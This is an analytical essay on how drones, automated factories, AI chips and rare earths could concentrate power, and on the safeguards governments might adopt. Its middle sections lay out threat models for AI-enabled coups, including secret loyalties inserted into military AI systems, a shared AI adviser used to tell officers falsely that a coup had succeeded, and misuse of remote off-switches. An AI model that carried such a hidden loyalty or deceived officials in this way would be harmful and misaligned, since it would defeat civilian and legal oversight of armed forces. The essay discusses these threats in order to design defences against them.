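Ukraine had about 3,000 drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, nearly all imported whole from China, according to an interview in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. Its Defence Ministry said the country made more than 4 million in 2025, and Wall (2026), in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*, reported a plan to make more than 7 million in 2026. Independent analysts expected 5 or 6 million, according to TechRadar. The figure of 10 million in TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* is what Ukraine says its factories could make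 in a year, not their actual output.

Figures for Russia are scarcer and older. President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, but outsiders have no good way to check this.

Ukraine now assembles almost all its own drones, mostly from a mix of local and imported parts. A study by Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, estimated how much of each part Ukrainian companies supplied in late 2025. The estimates rely on manufacturers' reports about themselves.

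| Part | Ukrainian-made share | Share thought possible within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | 100% |
| Radio links for control | 70% | 100% |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | 100% |
| Flight electronics | 25% | 75% |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | 90% |
| Electric motors | 12% | 50% |

Even these shares overstate Ukraine's independence, because motors made in Ukraine almost always contain Chinese magnets and Ukrainian battery packs usually contain Chinese cells. That may be why Kyiv Post could report that the share of Chinese parts had fallen to about 38% by 2025, even though a shortage of Chinese materials could still stop production.

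China has used its position in the drone market to restrict supplies. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, puts China's share of the world market for multirotor drones, which fly on several propellers, at about 80%. He found that China had restricted supplies to Ukraine while sending more components to Russia, which also depends on them. In December 2024 China also withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio. The Snake Island Institute describes prices tripling overnight and production lines stopping for lack of parts that cost pennies.

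Magnets and battery cells are therefore chokepoints for a country that needs millions of cheap drones, but they would do much less to stop a group that needed thousands. Ten thousand drones at $500 each would cost $5 million, and Ukraine makes that many in about a day. Tollast found that some non-Chinese parts cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones. If every part cost ten times as much, the total would rise to $50 million, or about one seven-hundredth of the cost of Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana.

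The buyer would also have an ordinary explanation, since a warehouse full of motors, unlike a secret store of highly enriched uranium, might belong to a toy company. Ukraine's first heavy bomber drones were closely based on farm drones, with motors toughened for work in wet fields, and many drones use the same kind of battery cells as electric cars. DJI, the largest Chinese drone maker, claimed in 2024 that farmers around the world were using 400,000 of its agricultural drones. DJI drones reached both armies in Ukraine despite a stated ban on exporting them to the war.

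Drone manufacturing also has no company as dominant as TSMC is in AI chips. More than 900 Ukrainian companies build drones and other unmanned systems. Supply controls would probably work better on explosives and ammunition, because governments already restrict them and few civilians need them in quantity. Such controls would hinder a company's private force much more than one assembled by a head of state, who could draw on the army's stores.

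### How fast could automated factories multiply?

Robots that could replace soldiers on the ground are much scarcer than drones. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made. The most recent doubling in the number of robots of all kinds had taken six years.

Factories have had robot arms stronger and more precise than a person's for half a century, but engineers had to program every movement because the arms could not see or think. That is a bigger obstacle than price. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, according to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. If AI removed the need to program every movement, the next bottleneck would be the machine tools needed to build robots in large numbers. Robots would also compete with cars and drones for motors, magnets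 and batteries.

Davidson and Hadshar ask what would happen if robots could do every job in the factories that make robots. More factories would then produce more robots, which could build more factories. They call this an industrial explosion. They describe their work as a rough research note and have limited confidence in it.

They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers. Their main estimate of how fast the robots and factories could multiply is:

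doubling time = value of the equipment and buildings ÷ value they produce in a year

In 2022 American manufacturing produced about half as much value as its equipment and buildings were worth, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI could run the factories well enough to cut this to a year or less.

Their second estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen the doubling time to one or two years because a new factory usually takes that long to build. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the paid human thinking involved in making a robot. Elsewhere in the note they put the initial doubling time at "a few years", so one year is a loose estimate.

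Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used a more detailed method, based on 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce everything it needs, including robots and chips. Its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it, the doubling time would be 20 months.

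The two studies roughly agree, but their agreement only modestly supports the one-year figure, because both rely on American production data and assume that AI can do all the physical work. Binder himself says that current AI is not close to doing everything people can do.

A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or ten years at a steady rate of one a year. Davidson and Hadshar expect experience to make robots cheaper, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings. On that assumption, the thousandfold increase would take 2 to 7.5 years. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, but they base this partly on how fast fruit flies and rats breed, which is weak evidence about factories.

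The start would be slower because almost none of these factories exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

### Mines, power stations and building sites

Automated factories would still need metals, electricity and land. A new mine can take more than a decade to open, partly because of exploration and permits, which robots might not speed up. Power stations and factories are also hard to hide. On this view, these limits would keep growth slow and visible enough for others to respond.

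Binder replies that there are enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's, and that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow growth. Only oil would run short, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would still double in about two years at today's costs. He also expects that if people had to keep doing one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one.

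The reply is more convincing about cost than about time. Mining's small share of output doesn't show how quickly anyone could open the mines that a sudden boom would need. Davidson and Hadshar add that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, but past economies mostly grew by a few per cent a year, and supplying one that doubled every year would be much harder.

None of this suggests growth would be hard to see. Binder's calculation describes a whole economy with its own mines, power stations and steelworks. A conspirator would have to own all of these or buy from people who do, and those people could ask questions or refuse to sell. Someone who began in secret with a few thousand robots would need years of conspicuous building to match a national army, even if the number of robots doubled every year.

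But outsiders who see a factory may not know what its owner will use it for. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that lawfully builds a vast number of general-purpose robots and switches its factories to weapons only when the government tries to break it up. The factories' conversion time, to use the nuclear term, would be short. The authorities would have years of warning but little legal reason to act on it, because American law allows a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively. Competition cases also often take years. Davidson and colleagues consider it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to build an army directly.

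Factories without workers would weaken another restraint on rulers, their need for taxpayers. Binder compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil money and can ignore its people. Norway has oil money and remains democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Authoritarian states might also have an advantage in building up automated industry, for reasons Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, which published *The Industrial Explosion*. Speed could matter because, if output doubled every year, a country that started two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival.

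### How small a force is enough?

A private force would not have to match a national army if a coup needs only a few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues cite three examples from a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

The Gabonese coup is a poor example. Davidson and colleagues date it to 1963, but it took place in February 1964, and French troops restored President M'Ba within about two days. It shows that a small force can capture a president, but also that a stronger force can reverse the coup if it chooses to fight.

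In Dahomey and Ghana, the coups succeeded because too few others fought back. Jerry Rawlings, who led the Ghanaian coup, had already ruled the country for a few months in 1979 and was popular with many soldiers. The numbers therefore measure how many people acted first, which can be far fewer than it would take to defeat an army that resisted. These examples were also chosen because they succeeded, whereas roughly half of the coups attempted between 1950 and 2010 failed.

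Davidson and colleagues list reasons why other soldiers stand aside during a coup, such as fear of bloodshed, confusion and a belief that the coup has wide support. AI could help a plotter create that belief. If most officers relied on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded.

On the other hand, a company's drones would have no popular following, and soldiers might be more willing to fire on machines than on fellow soldiers. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A modest drone force would be most dangerous where soldiers had already stopped expecting this loyalty from each other, or where machines had replaced the soldiers who might resist.

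### Restraints on people already inside

A supplier cannot refuse an input to a president who already commands an automated army, so Davidson and colleagues propose rules for how governments buy and control these machines. Most of these proposals would need new laws or contracts.

Governments could disclose their purchases more widely. Davidson and colleagues want substantial oversight of AI weapons development, so that neither a company nor a small group of officials could pursue it alone. They warn that a head of state could misuse procurement to build a personal guard. They also mention that projects get less oversight at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology. A legislature could enforce disclosure by withholding money. Disclosure would have to cover not only weapons but also general-purpose robots that someone could quickly arm. Even then, an order for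 10,000 drones might not stand out in an army that buys hundreds of thousands.

Splitting control would make it harder for one person to use the machines. Orders could pass through several officers, or require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. If each of three officials had a one-in-ten chance of going along with a coup, and they decided independently, all three would agree one time in a thousand. A president who appoints all three can choose people likely to agree, so someone else should appoint at least one of them. Armies will resist any procedure that slows them down in a war, which is a good reason to require extra approval only for operations inside the country.

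An army could also divide its orders among several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's machines would not be enough for a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that this fails if all the suppliers use the same company's AI to design their products. It may also fail if, as they claim, coups need few soldiers. With three equal suppliers, one disloyal company would still control a third of the machines, which might be enough if the others did nothing. Dividing orders therefore works only if the remaining machines, or people, would actively resist.

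One proposal for emergencies is a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. This would help if the machines turned against the government, but the holder of the switch could also disable the units that would oppose a coup. To prevent that, several people would need to hold switches, each for only part of the force.

The hardest rules to write are those on whom military AI should obey. Davidson and colleagues want these systems to follow the law, even when a commander insists that an illegal order is legal. They also want AI systems to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. A machine that reliably followed such rules might be a better check than a frightened soldier. But in a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what the law is. If the AI always deferred to a committee, the committee could seize power. If the AI decided for itself,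 a leader with a stronger AI adviser might find a legal argument that persuaded it. Davidson and colleagues have no full answer, and recommend testing the systems on very many difficult cases before anyone relies on them.

Outside auditors would also have to check that the machines follow their rules, which would require access to the model, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. The company could not be left to check itself, because its chief executive is one of the people most able to insert a secret loyalty. Its security would have to restrain senior executives as well as outsiders.

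A company could write limits into its contracts with a government, and the government could not change those terms alone. The government could still switch to a more compliant supplier, so a contract protects the public only if rival suppliers insist on similar terms or the law requires them. Courts and legislatures are more independent enforcers, but they need technical staff who understand the systems. In the United States, inspectors general investigate abuses inside government departments, but the president can dismiss them.

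Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards but argue that they would still help, because many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose and other powerful people would have reasons to defend the rules. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it against a leader whose staff could not refuse orders. The rules therefore need to be in place before AI can do the work of the people who would enforce them. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about loyal AI replacing staff in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. A legislature could require human staff in those posts now, while the burden would be minimal.

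## Do controls on physical inputs spread power or gather it?

People who supply a physical input can restrain a ruler by withholding it, as officials can by refusing an order. If thousands of workers control the supply, power is spread among many people, but a single government or company that controls it gains power over everyone else who needs the input.

### Coal miners and oil pipelines

*Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) links the rise of mass democracy to the way coal moved. Before coal, people got most of their energy from crops, wood, wind and water, which were spread thinly over the land. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries depended on coal that came from a few large fields and travelled to cities along a few railways and canals. Because the coal passed through so few places, the miners, railway workers and dockers who worked there could cut off energy that almost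 everyone used.

Mines were also good places to organise. Miners often worked in pairs, far from any supervisor, and decided for themselves where to cut. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries. German coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into supporting labour reforms.

In Mitchell's account, oil weakened this power. Producing it took fewer workers, they worked above ground where managers could watch them, and much of the oil moved by pipeline and tanker instead of rail. Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017), a post on Mitchell's book, describes how strikes influenced Winston Churchill's decision to move the Royal Navy from coal to oil. The Navy relied on coal from South Wales, where miners were striking. Churchill also wanted oil because it made warships faster.

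Coal did not guarantee democracy, since Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union both ran on it. Oil workers have had leverage too, and their 1978 strike in Iran helped bring down the Shah. Mitchell himself warns that forms of energy do not determine forms of politics, although the reviewer Mazen Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, thinks most of the book argues otherwise. The history supports a more modest claim, that a chokepoint can give ordinary people a veto if many of them have to work there.

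Stockpiles weaken that veto. Before the British miners' strike of 1984–85, the government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations, and the miners gave up after a year. A strike over AI chips would be even harder to win, because chips work for years instead of being used up like coal. A strike at TSMC would stop the production of new chips, but those already in data centres would keep running. A working data centre also needs few staff for the amount of computing it does, which makes it more like an oil pipeline than a coal mine.

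### Refusing and watching

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a chokepoint can instead strengthen one government. Global networks for money, goods and information tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an opponent off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or gather information about what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

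Their main example of both is the system banks use to send each other payment messages. The United States and its allies can force the companies that run it to hand over information and to exclude a country's banks. After President Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, American penalties also threatened foreign companies with no presence in the United States. The French finance minister complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

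By contrast, Farrell and Newman find that the United States can obtain information through the internet but can't make companies cut other states off from it, because it has no domestic institutions with that authority. A government's power over a hub therefore depends on its laws as well as the hub's location.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs developed, a more optimistic view that Farrell and Newman dispute. China's effort to build its own chip industry gives Keohane and Nye some support, but Huawei's output is still small. A state that uses a chokepoint often gives its rivals a reason to develop alternatives, though replacing ASML or TSMC could take many years.

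The United States can use both effects with AI chips. It can refuse export licences, and it can use licence applications, sales reports and customer checks to learn who is buying and renting chips. It does not control every stage of supply. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, which gives other governments some say, but the Netherlands has restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure.

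### Who holds the chips

The United States has authority over a very large amount of hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 72% and 71% figures are close by coincidence, since all five companies have data centres abroad and other companies own some of the chips in the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

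AI developers don't always own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Separating owners from users spreads power a little, because a cloud company could refuse to rent chips for a dangerous project. Google both owns chips and develops leading models, so it doesn't rely on an outside owner that could refuse.

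The same arrangement gives cloud companies power over their customers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls a company's control "private governance" when its terms work like public rules that customers can hardly negotiate. According to the paper, the risk to human rights is greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and nobody can review them effectively. A start-up that rents a few dozen chips can usually find another provider, but a developer that needs 100,000 has only a few to choose from. The largest providers are all American companies that the US government can regulate.

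*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines ways to share AI resources, argues that we should expect this concentration when an input is easy to measure and withhold. The properties that Sastry and colleagues thought made compute suitable for regulation also make it easy for a state or company to keep compute for itself.

### An exemption for American companies

The BIS rule of November 2026 gives an advantage to companies from the country imposing the controls. A Malaysian or Japanese company now needs an American licence to bring advanced chips to a data centre in Johor. An American cloud company can bring the same chips there without one if the exporter reports the sale in a monthly filing, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

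The difference has a security rationale. American authorities can fine or prosecute a parent company in the United States much more easily than one in Malaysia, and they still learn from the monthly reports where the chips went. The exemption also keeps the rule's limit on supplying computing power to Chinese companies.

But a company's nationality is a poor guide to its honesty. Supermicro is Californian, and its co-founder is among those charged over the alleged $2.5 billion diversion scheme. Of the five largest chip owners, all but Meta are major cloud companies, and some of their Asian competitors must now wait for permission to expand. BIS cites the risk of diversion, and there is no public evidence that it meant to help American companies. The rule is also too new for anyone to have measured its effect on competition. Even so, a rule that required licences from all buyers, or exempted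 any company that passed the same inspection, would have served the stated purpose without giving American companies this advantage.

The US government has also used its control to raise money. Gomes describes an August 2025 arrangement that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. The later H200 policy set the fee at 25%, though charging a fee doesn't reduce any danger the chips pose.

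### China's rare-earth controls

China has a similar lever in rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors, drones and weapons. It makes more than 90% of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, according to Australian Mining Review's *China suspends ban on exports to US* (2025).

In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China imposed export controls on seven rare earths. It announced much broader controls in October. These covered products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. A $100,000 machine could therefore need Chinese permission because of $100 worth of material. Global Trade Alert's *China* records that the controls also applied to foreign companies exporting Chinese rare earths from other countries. American chip controls similarly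 cover some foreign goods made with American technology.

China suspended the October controls for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. In return, the United States promised to suspend a new rule that extended its own export controls to subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese companies, according to *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD. The two governments had restrained each other, but the bargain did not make either system of control safer. The United States temporarily gave up a rule that would have made it harder for sanctioned companies to buy through subsidiaries.

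On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). Later that month it extended to 27 January a separate pause in its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China still requires licences and still forbids sales to American military users (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

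Short suspensions give China leverage in the trade talks, because the controls return unless it agrees to another extension. Chinese officials can also learn about foreign factories and weapons suppliers from licence applications, even those they approve, if exporters have to say who will use a material and for what.

### How much control would safety require?

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* contains the best-known case for much greater control. If a few people could easily destroy a city, he argues, governments would need to be able to watch almost everyone and stop an attack before it happened. He describes an extreme system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review it. He also thinks stronger global governance might be necessary, because one country that failed to police its people could endanger all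 the others.

Bostrom's argument is conditional, and he accepts that building a total surveillance system creates a risk of tyranny even if its builders don't intend to misuse it. Critics think he gives this risk too little weight. A tyrant with such a system could identify opponents before they organised, and under a tyrannical world government they would have no foreign country to flee to.

Critics make a similar objection to controls on chips. Gomes cites the researcher Vipra's warning that governments could use hardware controls to monitor and shut down any computing they found inconvenient, and that surveillance powers tend to spread to new purposes. Ansari adds that established AI companies might shape the rules to exclude competitors, and that corrupt officials could misuse a chip registry.

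Supporters of compute regulation concede much of this. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and greater concentration of power among the risks. A central record of who uses chips would attract spies, and a hacker might take over a remote off-switch. Sastry and colleagues also write, in a passage Gomes quotes, that regulating compute can "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

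The disagreement is largely about which danger is more likely. The evidence for the critics' fear is much firmer, because governments have abused surveillance many times and nobody has yet found an easy way to destroy a city. But that record is only limited reassurance, since a single such discovery might be disastrous.

Scarce inputs make the choice less stark because safety then requires less surveillance. If 8,000 people wanted to cause mass destruction and could do it with ordinary materials, a system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. If they needed thousands of chips instead, the authorities could watch a much smaller number of large buyers and leave everyone else alone.

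This advantage shrinks as a dangerous ability requires less hardware. To keep detecting the training runs that produce it, a government would eventually have to watch many ordinary businesses and universities instead of a small number of very large sites. If it kept lowering its threshold for long enough, a limited control on chips would become the kind of general surveillance that critics fear.

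### Would open models spread power?

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting downloadable models could make the world less equal and less safe. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, the groups of data centres that cloud companies use to serve customers, and only 30 of those have the graphics processors that AI uses. Many other countries can't train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it. If a government blocked downloads without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects some users to move to hidden or foreign services where nobody could check what they did.

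His evidence for this movement is mixed. Chip smuggling shows that determined buyers look for ways around a restriction. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Those employees probably wanted help with ordinary work, so the survey is weak evidence of where a dangerous user would go.

Gomes accepts that the same model file that gives a poor country more independence also lets an attacker remove the model's safeguards. Sharing the file does not give everyone equal power, either. A city government with 18 H100s could run one copy of Kimi K3, while an owner of 700,000 H100s could run nearly 39,000 copies. Open models therefore help many people get a given ability, including a dangerous one, but the largest chip owners can still use it on a far larger scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*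 (2026) sensibly concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe.

### Ways to limit the controller

Several designs could let a government restrict dangerous uses of chips while making its power harder to abuse, but each makes the control slower or less complete.

| Limit on the controller | Cost in speed or coverage | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| High thresholds | Misses dangerous work that needs little compute | Yes, in American and European AI rules |
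| Narrow data collection | May not reveal what the chips are doing | Partly, in cloud customer checks |
| Shared control of off-switches | Slower, and the holders may deadlock | Not for AI chips; some nuclear weapons controls need several people |
| Courts | Cases can take years | Yes, but US law limits review of export controls |
| Expiry dates | Protection may lapse during a dispute | Yes, for American surveillance powers |
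| International bodies | Slow to negotiate, and members can obstruct them | Yes, for nuclear material and chemical weapons |

High thresholds are the easiest way to keep most people outside the controls. Sastry and colleagues estimate that advanced AI chips for data centres were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so a rule limited to them would exempt almost all computing. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues said that renting this much computing would cost at least $100 million, but they calculated that price for a run the size of GPT-4's. At the same rates, 10^26 operations would have cost about $520 million. Few small organisations could have exceeded the threshold by accident. Because methods and chips improve, Sastry and colleagues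 recommend reviewing such rules at least once a year.

Narrow data collection, such as counting a customer's chip-hours without reading the customer's data, limits what a controller can learn about lawful users. Future chips might give an inspector only a yes-or-no answer on whether a computation followed the rules. Engineers developed a similar idea for checking nuclear warheads without revealing their design.

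*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements limited to verification add little to a government's power, because the government can't stop a chip from running and the owner can refuse to answer. Being able to refuse protects owners against secret spying, but it protects them less against pressure, because a government that controls the supply of new chips could treat every refusal as grounds for denying the next order.

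Shared control would prevent one government or company from shutting down chips alone. Suppose five governments each held a digital key, and each would wrongly agree to a shutdown one time in ten. If three had to agree, a wrongful shutdown would go ahead less than 1% of the time. If each would agree to a shutdown in 80% of real emergencies, at least three would agree about 94% of the time. But if all five had to agree, only about a third of justified shutdowns would happen. These figures assume the five decide independently, which close allies often don't do.

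The default in a deadlock matters as much as the number of keys. If chips run until the governments agree to stop them, a deadlock leaves a dangerous project running. If chips instead need regular permission to keep running, a deadlock could shut down hospitals and businesses that have done nothing wrong.

Courts can protect individuals from a controller that exceeds its authority. In 1996 an American court ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who objected to needing an export licence to publish encryption software, but the litigation continued for years. The main export control law, which Congress passed in 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. Officials can also act before the public comments, as with the November 2026 rule, which took effect on publication, 60 days before comments were due. Stronger court protection would therefore need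 new legislation, and judges would have to let officials act quickly in an emergency and review the decision afterwards.

Expiry dates, which Gomes recommends, force a government to justify its powers again. Congress attached them to 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. So expiry dates can work, but a legislature can also remove them. It is also dangerous to put the date on the relief instead of the restriction, as China did when it suspended its rare-earth restrictions, because the restrictions then return if nobody acts.

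An international body could stop one country from making all the decisions. Gomes proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA, with routine reports from chips, closer inspection when something looks wrong, and referral to an enforcement body after serious violations. Regional organisations such as the African Union could carry out some checks, so that rich countries would not be the only inspectors. He also wants civil society groups to have seats, access to the agency's records and the right to challenge its decisions.

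Nuclear and chemical inspections show that countries can create international inspection agencies. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to its bombed sites shows how little an agency can do when a member resists and powerful states disagree about the response. An effective AI agency would need to enter data centres in the United States and China, the countries with the most to inspect and the most power to refuse. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty never required the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspection at home.
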